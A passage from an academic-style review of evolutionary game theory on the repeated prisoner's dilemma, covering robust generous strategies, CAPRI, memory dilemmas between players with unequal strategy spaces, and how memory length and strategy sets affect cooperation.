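times its partner's. (Stewart and Plotkin state the condition for the inverse ratio.) The limit is 1.25 for N = 3, 1.73 for N = 10 and 1.97 for N = 100, and it approaches 2 in very large populations.

With b = 3 and c = 1, strategies that always return cooperation can forgive up to 11 per cent of defections under this condition when N = 3, 24 per cent when N = 10 and 28 per cent when N = 100. Generous tit-for-tat forgives 67 per cent, which is too many. A constant defector earns 2 against it, the same as the residents earn from one another.

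Stewart and Plotkin also proved that in any population larger than two, selection favours robust generous strategies as replacements for zero-determinant strategies that do not sustain full cooperation, including extortion. In simulations with N = 100, populations limited to zero-determinant strategies evolved from extortion to generosity. When newcomers could use any memory-one strategy, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. In contests among well-known strategies in populations of 2 to 1,000, defectors tended to dominate the smallest populations, while generous strategies and win-stay lose-shift did well in larger ones.

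Which of these two did better varied with population size, mutation rate and the other strategies present. Win-stay lose-shift is not robust in Stewart and Plotkin's sense, even when c < b/2, because a newcomer in a finite population can overcome its initial disadvantage by chance.

Generous strategies are also robust against newcomers with longer memories. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory cannot improve a newcomer's payoff against memory-one residents. It could raise what newcomers earn from each other, but two players cannot average more than b − c each, which the residents already earn. Extortioners lack this protection because they earn nothing from one another.

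Robustness does not rule out neutral drift, however: unconditional cooperators can spread among generous residents just as they can among tit-for-tat players.

### Partners, rivals and CAPRI

Researchers now often divide strategies into partner strategies and rival strategies. Two players using the same partner strategy earn the mutual-cooperation payoff, and if an opponent's defection pushes a player using a partner strategy below that payoff, the opponent must fall below it too. A player using a rival strategy never earns less than the opponent. Generous zero-determinant strategies are partners, while extortion and constant defection are rivals. Partners tend to do well in large populations and rivals in small ones.

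Without errors, tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival. Noise makes it much harder to be both, because a partner must forgive accidental defections and a rival must punish deliberate ones, and the two look alike. Murase and Baek searched the deterministic strategies for ones that restore cooperation after rare errors and that no opponent can outscore. They found none with a memory of one round, 8 with two rounds and about 7 trillion with three, which is fewer than one in a million of the three-round strategies.

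Murase and Baek chose a strategy that people can easily understand and named it CAPRI after its five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation; accept punishment for your own mistake; punish the other player's defection once; recover cooperation when either player cooperates after mutual defection; and in all other cases, defect. The third round of memory matters when the other player defects again immediately after the punishment.

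| Situation | Moves of the player who punishes | Moves of the other player |
|---|---|---|
| One accidental defection, CAPRI | C D C C | D C C C |
| Repeated defection, same rules with two rounds of memory | C D C C | D C D C |
| Repeated defection, CAPRI | C D C D | D C D C |

The punishing player in the middle row remembers only two rounds, in which it played D and then C while the other player played C and then D. It would remember the same moves if it had defected by mistake and then accepted punishment, so it cooperates, and the other player can defect twice for every punishment. If it remembered a third round, it could tell who defected first.

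Murase and Baek prove that a strategy that is both partner and rival is robust in a population of any size and at any selection strength. Their simulations used N = 50, b = 3, c = 1 and one error per thousand moves as the standard case. CAPRI dominated under almost all the conditions they tested, but it was less common in populations of two or when errors were extremely rare.

CAPRI's competitors in the main comparison used reactive strategies, so the simulations show little about how it would do against many other long-memory strategies. Murase and Baek also introduced CAPRI ready-made. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* emphasises that whether selection could find such a strategy by itself is a separate question.

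With more players, a strategy needs even more memory to be both partner and rival. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) extended CAPRI to games in which n players decide whether to contribute to a common pool. Such a strategy must remember at least n rounds, and the paper's version uses 2n − 1, or five for three players. One difficulty is that a third player may not be able to tell whether one of the others is correcting a mistake or exploiting the group.

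## Players with unequal memory: when the smaller strategy space wins

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory brings no advantage against a fixed memory-one opponent. It should do no harm either, because a player can always ignore what it remembers. Schmid and colleagues modelled games in which both players keep looking for better strategies. In these games, players with less memory often earn more than partners with more memory, and can replace them in a population even though everyone then earns less. This happens more because of how the players search for strategies than because of what they remember.

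### How the players learn

Two players repeat the donation game indefinitely. Each is limited to one of three strategy spaces. An unconditional (U) strategy consists of one probability of cooperating, a reactive (R) strategy of two, and a memory-one (M) strategy of four. The benefit b is always 1, so the cost c equals the cost-to-benefit ratio.

Both players start with random strategies. At each step, chance picks one of them to reconsider. That player draws a random alternative from its own strategy space, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for each probability, and works out what the alternative would earn against the partner's current strategy. It then switches with probability

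1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where π is its current payoff, π′ is the payoff of the alternative and β is the selection strength. The player may therefore adopt a worse alternative, which happens often under weak selection and rarely under strong selection.

Researchers call this process introspection dynamics. The formula has the same form as the imitation rule, but the player compares two of its own strategies instead of looking at someone else's payoff. This suits unequal players because, as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out, they can consider whether a strategy would work for them, not just whether it works for another player. A reactive player, for instance, could not copy win-stay lose-shift from a memory-one partner.

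Schmid and colleagues simulated a billion steps for each pairing of strategy spaces and averaged the payoffs over the whole run. A player's average therefore includes the payoffs from the bad strategies it tried.

The case of two U players is simple enough to solve exactly. If a U player changes its probability of cooperating from p to p′, and its partner is also unconditional, its payoff changes by c(p − p′) whatever the partner's strategy is. In the long run, the likelihood of finding the player at p is proportional to e^(−βcp), so its average rate of cooperation is

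1/(βc) − 1/(e^(βc) − 1).

With c = 0.6 and β = 10, the cooperation rate is 16.4 per cent. Each player then earns 0.4 × 0.164 = 0.066, the same payoff as in the simulations. When β is close to zero, payoffs hardly affect U players' choices, so they cooperate about half the time. As β grows, they approach constant defection.

### Who wins the matches

With β = 100, reactive players beat memory-one players at every cost c tested, from 0.1 to 0.9. At c = 0.2, for example, the reactive player averages 0.402 and the memory-one player 0.377. At that cost, both also beat an unconditional partner, the memory-one player by 0.240 to 0.177 and the reactive player by 0.246 to 0.138. From c = 0.5 upwards, memory-one players lose even to unconditional ones.

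In the donation game, winning a match means only that a player cooperated less often than its partner, because the difference between their payoffs is (b + c) times the difference between their cooperation rates. At c = 0.2, the reactive player wins because it cooperates in 47.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 49.7 per cent for the memory-one player.

The ranking is different when both players are of the same type. At c = 0.2, two memory-one players earn 0.478 each, two reactive players 0.382 and two unconditional players 0.040. Mutual cooperation would earn each player 0.8, so these payoffs correspond to cooperation in about 60, 48 and 5 per cent of rounds.

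The winners also change with selection strength. The last column of the table sums each strategy space's average payoffs against all three spaces, including itself.

| Selection strength β | Wins most matches | Highest self payoff | Highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | M (R at c = 0.1) | U |
| 10 | U | M (R at c = 0.1 and 0.2) | R (U at c = 0.8 and 0.9) |
| 100 | R | M | M up to c = 0.3, then R |
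| 1000 | R (M at c = 0.1) | M | M up to c = 0.7, then R |

Memory-one players do best against each other in nearly every case, but they win most of their matches only if selection is very strong and cooperating means giving up very little payoff. Weak selection favours players with no memory.

### How a smaller space takes over

To find out which strategy spaces would spread, Schmid and colleagues imagined a large population in which each member has one of the three spaces and meets the others at random. Players revise their strategies quickly, while the shares of the three spaces change slowly under replicator dynamics. The payoffs from the matches define a new game in which the choice is between strategy spaces. With c = 0.6 and β = 10, the payoffs of this new game are as follows.

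| Payoff to | Against M | Against R | Against U |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.154 | 0.106 | 0.047 |
| R | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
| U | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.066 |

In a population of memory-one players, each player earns 0.154. A rare reactive player earns 0.184 in that population and a rare unconditional player earns 0.187, so both types spread. When each type makes up a third of the population, reactive players average 0.141, unconditional players 0.125 and memory-one players 0.102. Reactive players earn more than memory-one players against every type of partner, so memory-one players die out whatever the starting shares.

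Unconditional players outscore memory-one players by 0.187 to 0.047 and reactive players by 0.121 to 0.099, but they do not take over. They earn only 0.066 against each other, while a reactive player earns 0.099 against them. Reactive players also earn more against each other (0.140) than unconditional players earn against them (0.121). Once the memory-one players are gone, reactive players therefore replace the unconditional ones as well.

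The population ends up with 0.140 per player instead of 0.154. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma, meaning that a different strategy space can invade the one with the highest self payoff. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because a player earns more with R than with M, whichever space its partner has, yet two M players earn more than two R players.

The loss is small in this example, with cooperation falling from 38.5 to 35 per cent of rounds. Even the memory-one population earned far less than the 0.4 that full cooperation would bring, and stronger selection does not close this gap. At β = 100 and the same cost, two memory-one players earn only 0.084 each.

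Memory dilemmas are common when selection is weak. At β = 1, unconditional players take over for every value of the cost, and at β = 10 memory-one players never survive. With stronger selection, the result depends on the cost, as the payoffs for β = 100 show. If no unconditional players are present, reactive players displace memory-one players when their share of the population is above the value in the last column.

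| Cost c | R against M | M against M | R against R | M against R | Share R must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.566 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.559 | M always takes over |
| 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.478 | 0.382 | 0.377 | about 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.322 | 0.267 | 0.248 | about 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.156 | about 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.091 | R always takes over |

Reactive players win the match in every row. At c = 0.3, however, a rare reactive player earns 0.288 in a population of memory-one players who earn 0.322 from each other, so it cannot invade. Reactive players have the advantage if they are already common, because they earn 0.267 from each other and memory-one players earn only 0.248 from them. Either type can therefore hold the population, depending on which was more common at the start. By c = 0.5, memory-one players no longer earn enough from each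 other to make up for the matches they lose. Stronger selection raises this boundary. At β = 1000, a memory-one population is still stable at c = 0.4, and so is a reactive one.

### Why fewer choices can be an advantage

Schmid and colleagues think players with smaller strategy spaces win because they reach extreme behaviour sooner. When selection is weak or cooperation is costly, full cooperation rarely lasts, and a player needs to switch quickly from a cooperative strategy to one that mostly defects. Random memory-one strategies usually produce middling cooperation rates. In a million simulated pairs, players with less memory were more likely to cooperate almost always or almost never, both at the start and after ten learning steps with c = 0.5 and β = 10.

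Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, a randomly drawn strategy is less likely to cooperate in fewer than a tenth of the rounds if it has more memory. The chance is 10 per cent for an unconditional strategy, which has a single probability of cooperating. It is 2 per cent for a reactive strategy, whose rate of cooperation is the average of its two probabilities, and 0.7 per cent for a memory-one strategy, whose behaviour depends on four probabilities.

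If this explanation is right, changing how players draw new strategies should change who wins. Schmid and colleagues tried three other ways of drawing them. The percentages in the table are the chances of cooperating in fewer than a tenth of the rounds with the same random partner. They follow from the sampling rules alone.

| How players draw new strategies | U | R | M | Memory dilemma in the simulations |
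|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 10% | 2% | 0.7% | Present |
| Values near 0 and 1 more likely | 20% | 7% | 4% | Present, little changed |
| Four random numbers, averaged for R and U | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | Gone |
| Four random numbers, most extreme ones used for R and U | 30% | 6% | 0.7% | Present |

In the averaging variant, every player draws four random numbers. A memory-one player uses them as they are, a reactive player averages them in pairs to get its two probabilities, and an unconditional player averages all four. With β = 100, memory-one players had the highest self and total payoffs at every cost value, and no other strategy space could invade them. In the variant with extreme numbers, a reactive player keeps the number closer to 0 or 1 from each pair, and an unconditional player keeps the most extreme of the four. The memory dilemma returned in this variant,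 even though every player again drew four numbers.

These two tests are good evidence that access to extreme behaviour determines which type wins. They do not show who would win if all players had equal access to it, because averaging overcorrects. In the simple case above, it makes extreme behaviour about seven times rarer for U and R players than for M players, so the advantage shifts to M players. With β = 10, averaging also gave reactive players the highest self payoff at most costs, but memory-one players had the highest total, so the type that cooperated best with its own kind again did not score best overall.

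The dilemma became stronger when Schmid and colleagues let players keep drawing random strategies until they found one they accepted, instead of drawing only once per step. This suggests that wasted draws are not why players with more memory lose. Memory-one players usually found strategies only slightly better than their old ones, while players with less memory made larger jumps. At β = 10, unconditional players then had the highest total payoff at every cost. Self payoffs also fell, so a more persistent search did not help players cooperate.

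Imitation had the opposite effect. In another variant, a player revising its strategy copied its partner 5 per cent of the time. A memory-one player could copy a reactive partner's strategy directly, while a reactive player with a memory-one partner adopted the reactive strategy that best fitted the partner's behaviour. The payoffs of unequal partners moved closer together, and both memory-one and reactive populations became stable over a wide range of costs at β = 100.

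### Longer memories and other games

Schmid and colleagues also found an advantage for less memory when they matched memory-one players with memory-two players, who respond to both players' moves in the last two rounds and so have sixteen probabilities to choose. With c = 0.5 and β = 10, two memory-two players earned more from each other than two memory-one players did. When the two types met, the memory-one player gained a clear advantage in fewer than a hundred learning steps. At this selection strength, memory-one players had the advantage at every cost from 0.1 to 1.

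A systematic test with three rounds of memory was not feasible, because simulations of at most about a billion strategies would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies.

Memory dilemmas also appear outside the prisoner's dilemma. Schmid and colleagues varied the payoffs to cover three other games. In the snowdrift game, a player does best to cooperate with a defector and to defect against a cooperator. In the stag hunt, each player does best to match the other's move. In the harmony game, cooperation is always the better move. With β = 100, memory dilemmas were frequent in both the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma.

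The harmony game and, less often, the stag hunt produced a reverse memory dilemma, in which a smaller strategy space has the highest self payoff but a larger one can invade it. The extreme-behaviour explanation fits the smaller space having the highest self payoff, since the best extreme behaviour in a harmony game is constant cooperation, which players with few choices find sooner. With β = 10, memory dilemmas covered almost the whole range of prisoner's dilemmas, and the reverse dilemma occurred only in a weaker form, in which reactive and unconditional players coexisted.

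### Is memory the problem, or random search?

A memory-one player could play exactly as its simpler rivals do, but in this model it almost never does. In a reactive strategy, the four cooperation probabilities form two equal pairs. If a memory-one player draws all four independently, the chance that both pairs come within 0.05 of matching is about 1 per cent. The model puts no penalty on memory, so the disadvantage comes entirely from searching a larger space at random.

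A player with more memory could search for strategies differently. In the simulations for *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek first drew how many of each player's past moves a new strategy would take into account, then drew the strategy itself. They did this because short-memory strategies would otherwise hardly ever appear in a large space. With at most one round of memory, the same procedure would make a quarter of all new strategies unconditional and another quarter reactive. None of Schmid and colleagues' variants lets memory-one players search this way, so it is unknown how large their disadvantage would be under a more sensible search.

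The players also draw each new strategy independently of earlier ones, so a memory-one player learns nothing from a failed alternative about where a better one might be. By contrast, the training that produced the strong memory-one strategy in the computer tournaments kept the best variants and built new ones from them. However, Schmid and colleagues' players know exactly what an untried strategy would earn against their partner. A real agent would have to estimate this from the partner's moves, and a longer memory could help with that.

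Separate evidence shows that a short memory need not be a weakness. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied players who respond to a fixed number of the opponent's latest moves. They identified the partner strategies available to such players and found that these can sustain cooperation in equilibrium even against an opponent with a longer memory. This result concerns strategies already in place, whereas Schmid and colleagues' result concerns how players find them. The memory dilemma is also consistent with the finding in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) that longer memory promotes cooperation in infinitely repeated games when everyone shares the same strategy space.

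### Gradual learners and a different kind of exploitation

Players with more information can also lose when learning involves no random search. *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2021) studies players who gradually adjust each probability of cooperating in the direction that raises their payoff. In the first experiment, memory-one and reactive players learned against a fixed opponent. The reactive players improved faster because they had fewer probabilities to adjust, but the memory-one players ended with the higher payoff, as expected from their larger strategy space.

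The result changed when both players learned. Fujimoto and Kaneko started a memory-one player and a reactive player from 10,000 random pairs of strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some pairs ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In others, the reactive player came to exploit the memory-one player, but never the reverse. The exploiting and exploited strategies followed each other in cycles, like predator and prey numbers. At the centre of these cycles, the reactive player earned 2.5 per round and the memory-one player earned 1, the same as from mutual defection.

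The memory-one player loses because it learns to be generous after its own defections. Suppose a reactive player already exploits its partner, and the partner begins to take its own last move into account. The partner can now raise its payoff by cooperating more often after it has defected, sometimes even if the reactive player defected too. This helps end spells of mutual defection, but most of the gain goes to the reactive player. Each adjustment raises the memory-one player's payoff, but together they leave it open to exploitation.

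Schmid and colleagues regard this finding as strikingly similar to their own and take it as a sign that their result does not depend on the exact learning process. The similarity is weaker than they suggest, because Fujimoto and Kaneko found exploitation only if the two payoffs in a round with one defector add up to more than the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection combined. The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs meet this condition, since 5 + 0 is more than 3 + 1. In the donation game, both sums equal b − c, so the condition fails and gradual learners end in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Generosity learned in this way therefore cannot explain why reactive players win in Schmid and colleagues' model, which uses the donation game for its main results.

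Unequal memory seems to matter under many kinds of learning. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) cites earlier work in which players with different memory lengths earned different payoffs under several learning rules, including Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each move's value.

### When a whole population has fewer options

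In *Individual strategies in complementarity games and population dynamics*, Jost and Li (2004) found an advantage for players with less information in a bargaining game. Their model pairs buyers with sellers at random. The buyer offers an amount between 0 and K, and the seller asks for an amount in the same range. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the buyer gains K minus its offer, and the seller gains only what it asked for. Otherwise, neither gains anything.

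Any price can be an equilibrium in this complementarity game. If everyone else bids 20, a buyer who offers more overpays, and one who offers less gets no deal. The same reasoning applies to sellers, so the history of play determines which side gets the better price.

Jost and Li simulated 400 buyers and 400 sellers. After every 1,000 rounds, the players with the highest gains had the most offspring in the next generation. In the simplest version, each player always makes the same bid. In others, a player uses a look-up table that gives its next bid for each possible bid by its last opponent. With K = 49 there are 50 possible bids, so this table has 50 entries, and one that covers the last two opponents has 2,500.

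In one simulation, buyers remembered one round and sellers two. The price settled at 20, below the midpoint of about 25, so each buyer gained 29 from a deal and each seller 20. When the researchers swapped the memory lengths, the sellers got the better price. Players with fixed bids also had a slight advantage over players with one-round tables in most runs.

The small strategy space helps here because its players settle on a narrow range of bids while their opponents are still adapting. Suppose that sellers make fixed bids and buyers use look-up tables. Selection improves only the table entries for demands that sellers actually make. If a mutant seller asks for more, buyers use entries that selection has never tested, so they respond more or less at random. Some of the higher demands succeed, and the seller has more offspring. As high demands become common, buyers who do not raise their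 offers lose too many deals and die out. The price has then moved in the sellers' favour, and it can stay there because any price is an equilibrium.

Adapting faster helps players in both this model and Schmid and colleagues'. When both sides used one-round tables in the complementarity game, the rate of successful deals levelled off after about ten generations, compared with almost a hundred for two-round tables. The faster players in this game establish a favourable price that the other side then has to accept, whereas those in the donation game reach defection sooner and avoid being exploited.

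The two models also differ in who benefits from less memory. In the memory dilemma, an individual gains by having the smaller strategy space, but the population loses. Jost and Li describe almost the reverse. A single player who used more information could do better than others on its own side, but the side as a whole gets a better price if its members use less. Buyers meet only sellers, so they cannot benefit from extra memory by cooperating better with each other, as memory-one players do.

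Jost and Li's evidence is weaker than Schmid and colleagues' because Jost and Li show individual runs and describe the general tendency without reporting how often each side won. The advantage also did not always last. Players with fixed bids started well against opponents who imitated successful members of their own population, but the imitators could overtake them after 1,000 generations or more.

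Sometimes the outcome depends mainly on which option a player lacks. In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same two-stage method as Schmid and colleagues for a game in which players can cooperate, defect or opt out. If either player opts out, both receive 0.25. Players have different subsets of these options and choose among them by introspection.

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and strong selection (β = 10), players who can only cooperate or opt out lose to those who can cooperate or defect, by 0.33 to 1.00, and to those who can defect or opt out, by 0.13 to 0.53. But they earn the full 2.00 from each other, while two players of either other type earn at most 0.24 each. When Zhang and colleagues let all seven possible sets of options compete under strong selection, players who could only cooperate or opt out took over if the benefit was high enough,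 displacing even those who had all three options. With very weak selection (β = 0.1), players who always opted out took over instead.

Here the players with the smaller strategy set win, and cooperation increases. Without the option to defect, they cannot undermine cooperation with each other, and under strong selection they quickly opt out when a partner exploits them. In Schmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, every player can defect, and players with a smaller strategy space benefit mainly because they discover defection sooner.

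## Giving a whole population more or fewer strategies

In the models of unequal memory, players with fewer options could gain at the expense of players with more. When everyone has the same options, nobody has that advantage, and the outcome depends on which strategies are available. Removing strategies harms cooperation if players lose the means to punish defectors or recover from mistakes, but helps if they lose a profitable way to defect, such as waiting until the last round to do so. Adding strategies can also help or harm cooperation, because any new strategy may be able to invade the population.

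### Memory and randomness

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, compared four strategy spaces. Strategies were either reactive or memory-one, and either deterministic or free to use any probability of cooperating. They modelled a Moran process with 100 players, 1 per cent noise and mutations so rare that the whole population usually used one strategy. They set the benefit of cooperation, b, to 1, so its cost, c, equals the cost-to-benefit ratio.

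Deterministic reactive players have only four strategies: constant defection, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and its reverse, which cooperates only after a defection. A single tit-for-tat player took over a population of defectors 1.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 1 per cent expected of a neutral mutant. But noise causes long runs of retaliation between tit-for-tat players, so unconditional cooperators replaced them, and defectors then replaced the cooperators. In one example, the population played constant defection 61.9 per cent of the time. With noise, unconditional cooperators cooperate with each other in 99 per cent of rounds, while tit-for-tat players and players of the reverse strategy each do so with their own kind in half. The overall cooperation rate must therefore have been between 20 and 38 per cent.

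There are sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, including win-stay lose-shift. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, win-stay lose-shift prevailed in the population 26.0 per cent of the time and constant defection 10.9 per cent. When the reduction was large, win-stay lose-shift fell to 7.8 per cent and constant defection rose to 26.6 per cent. With strong selection and a small reduction, win-stay lose-shift reached almost 100 per cent, so players cooperated in about 97 per cent of rounds.

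| Strategy space | Cooperative strategy that selection favours most | Cost below which this holds under weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reactive | None | Constant defection leads at every cost |
| Probabilistic reactive | A generous strategy | about 0.25 |
| Deterministic memory-one | Win-stay lose-shift | about 0.46 |
| Probabilistic memory-one | A variant of win-stay lose-shift | about 0.45 |

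When the cost of cooperation was low, allowing probabilistic strategies increased cooperation among reactive players but reduced it among memory-one players. Reactive players benefited because generous tit-for-tat is a probabilistic strategy. Among memory-one players, many strategies close to win-stay lose-shift do almost as well against it, so they can replace it by chance, and some of them are easier for defectors to invade. Others recover slowly from mistakes. For example, the strategy (1, 0, 0, x) cooperates with probability x after mutual defection. If x is 1, as in win-stay lose-shift, two players using the strategy return to mutual cooperation one round after mutual defection. If no further mistakes occur, the return takes 6 rounds on average when x is 0.5 and 118 when x is 0.1.

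The slow strategies have an advantage when c, the amount a player gives up to cooperate, is high. A constant defector who meets one earns x/(1 + x) per round. With c = 0.6, mutual cooperation brings each player 0.4. Defectors earn 0.5 against win-stay lose-shift, so it cannot keep them out, but a variant with x below two-thirds can. This protection does not last, because variants with a higher x recover faster from mistakes and can spread until defectors are able to invade. Baek and colleagues found that probabilistic memory-one players could nevertheless cooperate more than deterministic ones when c was high. The difference was largest when errors were very rare and most new strategies had probabilities near 0 or 1.

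At intermediate costs, weak selection favoured the memory-one strategy (0, 1, 0, 0), which cooperates only if it has just cooperated with a defector. When two such players meet, they usually defect until one cooperates by mistake. That player then keeps cooperating until another mistake ends the spell, so each cooperates in a quarter of all rounds. A constant defector would do better than the residents by exploiting these spells. But a randomly drawn strategy almost always has some chance of cooperating in return, which ends the spell, so it earns no more than it would among constant defectors. The resident strategy can persist because the mutants that could displace it almost never arise.

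Baek and colleagues conclude that more complex strategies do not guarantee more cooperation. In their model, players generally cooperated more when they could remember their own last move, while the effect of randomness depended on the players' other abilities and on the cost of cooperating.

### How many cooperative strategies can resist invasion

As memories get longer, the number of strategies grows too fast to examine each one. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, instead measured the share of strategies sustaining cooperation that can resist every strategy that does not sustain it. They call this share the volume of robust cooperative strategies, and they measured the volume of robust defecting strategies the same way.

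In both cooperative and defecting populations, neutral drift can replace even a robust strategy with one that behaves the same way but is open to invasion. The relative sizes of the two volumes therefore determine how much time the population spends cooperating over a long period.

Stewart and Plotkin studied public-goods games, in which each of n players decides whether to contribute C to a common pool. Each contribution produces a benefit B, which all n players share equally. A player's chance of contributing depends on how often it and the others contributed in the last m rounds. With two players, a strategy consists of (m + 1)² such probabilities: four for one round of memory, nine for two and sixteen for three.

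Longer memory made cooperation more robust relative to defection in two-player games, because it lets players detect and punish rare departures from what everyone else is doing. Such punishment takes away much of what a defector could gain in a cooperative population, but it changes little for a rare cooperator among defectors, since the others would have defected anyway.

Larger groups have the opposite effect. A player who stops contributing saves C but loses its own share of the benefit, B/n. With C = 1 and B = 1.2, it gains 0.40 per round in a group of two and 0.88 in a group of ten. Punishment also becomes less effective. If groups are small compared with the population, cooperators play most of their games without the defector and earn the full payoff from cooperation in those games. If the whole population plays one game, punishment lowers the punishers' payoffs too. Only strategies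 resembling tit-for-tat can then be both cooperative and robust, and they are unstable under noise.

Stewart and Plotkin then let memory evolve in a population of ten, with the same values of C and B. All players started with one round of memory, and mutations could add or remove a round. In two-player games, memory grew, cooperators became more common than defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. These games are equivalent to a donation game with b = 0.6 and c = 0.4, where c is too large relative to b for win-stay lose-shift to keep out defectors. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

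No invader can beat a robust strategy, so a longer memory gives no direct advantage against one. Longer memory spread because long-memory strategies were better at invading fragile populations. The memory dilemma had the opposite result, although players with different memories competed in both. One likely reason is that players here copied complete strategies from successful members of the population, while those in the memory dilemma searched for strategies themselves and received the payoffs from bad ones along the way.

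### What players can do with two or three rounds

Longer memory also lets a player adjust its response to how often its partner has defected. Glynatsi and colleagues calculated how forgiving a player who responds only to the partner's latest moves can be without making defection profitable. If the player only counts defections, and the partner defected in k of the last n rounds, it may cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b). With b = 3 and c = 1, the limits are as follows.

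| Rounds remembered | After one defection | After two defections | After three defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | – | – |
| 2 | 83% | 67% | – |
| 3 | 89% | 78% | 67% |

The limits for two rounds come from two ways of exploiting a forgiving partner. A constant defector earns b times the partner's probability of cooperating after two defections. This must not exceed b − c per round, so the probability can be at most 1 − c/b, or 67 per cent. An opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting always has one defection in the last two rounds. If the partner then cooperates with probability r, the opponent earns 2br − c over two rounds. This must not exceed 2(b − c), so r can be at most 1 − c/(2b), or 83 per cent.

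A player who considers the order of moves has more freedom, because only the average of its responses to the two possible orders has to stay below 83 per cent. It can always cooperate with a partner who defected and then cooperated, if it cooperates no more than 67 per cent of the time with one who cooperated and then defected. With three rounds, the number of conditions rises from three to six.

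Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated populations that began with constant defection and received randomly drawn mutants. Increasing memory from one round to three raised cooperation among players who used the order of moves but had almost no effect among those who only counted moves. This is probably because longer memory gave the counting players new strategies but also removed some they had before. A player who counts over two rounds cannot use tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat, because both depend on which move came last.

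*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* adds networks, in which players meet and imitate only their neighbours. The model gives the benefit-to-cost ratio above which players cooperate more than half the time under weak selection. If this ratio is τ for a single round on a given network, then for a repeated game it is

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

where L depends on the strategy space. In endless games without errors, L is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies and about 2.2 for deterministic memory-one strategies. In a population of N players who all meet each other, τ is −(N − 1), and the negative value means that no benefit is large enough in a single round.

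| Population | Single round | Reactive strategies | Memory-one strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 players who all meet | None is enough | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Network with τ = 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

In these endless games, L keeps falling as memory grows, so cooperation needs a smaller benefit. Longer memory helps less in short games because players have little history to use. Reactive strategies support cooperation better than memory-one strategies in short games and when errors are common. For deterministic reactive strategies, however, even a tiny error rate removes the whole benefit of repetition. This agrees with Baek and colleagues' result that selection favours no cooperative strategy in that space. Under weak selection all strategies remain almost equally common, so the thresholds show the direction of selection but do not imply high levels of cooperation.

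### Adding strategies to a game with a known end

Extra strategies can change how a population evolves even when they leave the standard prediction of game theory unchanged. If both players know which round is the last, defecting in that round is safe. Since nobody will cooperate in the last round, players have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round until only constant defection remains.

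*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) examined whether evolution follows the backward induction argument. A ten-round game has about 10^308 possible strategies, so the paper compared two small sets. In the simple set, each player cooperates up to a certain round, as long as its partner does, and then defects. The extended set adds Convincers, who cooperate in the first two rounds whatever happens, and Followers, who defect first but switch to cooperation if their partner cooperated. After these opening moves, both behave like the players in the simple set. Backward induction still leads to defection throughout in both sets.

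One example used payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 1.33 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A population of full cooperators first lost ground to players who defected in round ten, then to those who defected in round nine, and so on. With the simple set of strategies, frequent mutations could bring cooperation back, but Lindgren and Verendel proved that a population of defectors is stable if the mutation rate is low enough.

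With the extended set, cooperation kept returning. Against a constant defector, a Follower earns the same as another constant defector would, so selection doesn't stop Followers from accumulating and giving Convincers someone to cooperate with. A Convincer who cooperates to the end earns 9 points with a Follower who does the same and 1.6 with a constant defector, while two defectors earn 2 each. When Convincers are rare, they therefore do better than defectors once such Followers exceed about 5 per cent of the population. Cooperation then spreads, and players who defect slightly earlier than their partners begin to undermine it again.

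The cycles occurred for a wider range of payoffs in longer games. For some payoffs, the population could instead settle into stable defection, depending on where it started. As Lindgren and Verendel lowered the mutation rate, Followers took longer to accumulate and the cooperative part of each cycle shrank towards zero, which weakens the evidence for lasting cooperation.

### Limiting complexity and charging for it

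A strategy's complexity can be measured by how many rounds the player remembers, or by the number of states in a finite automaton that plays it. Like the finite-state machines in the computer tournaments, these automata have a fixed set of states, and here each state specifies a move. Unconditional cooperation needs one state, while tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) credits Abraham Neyman with showing that limits on the number of states can make cooperation rational in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

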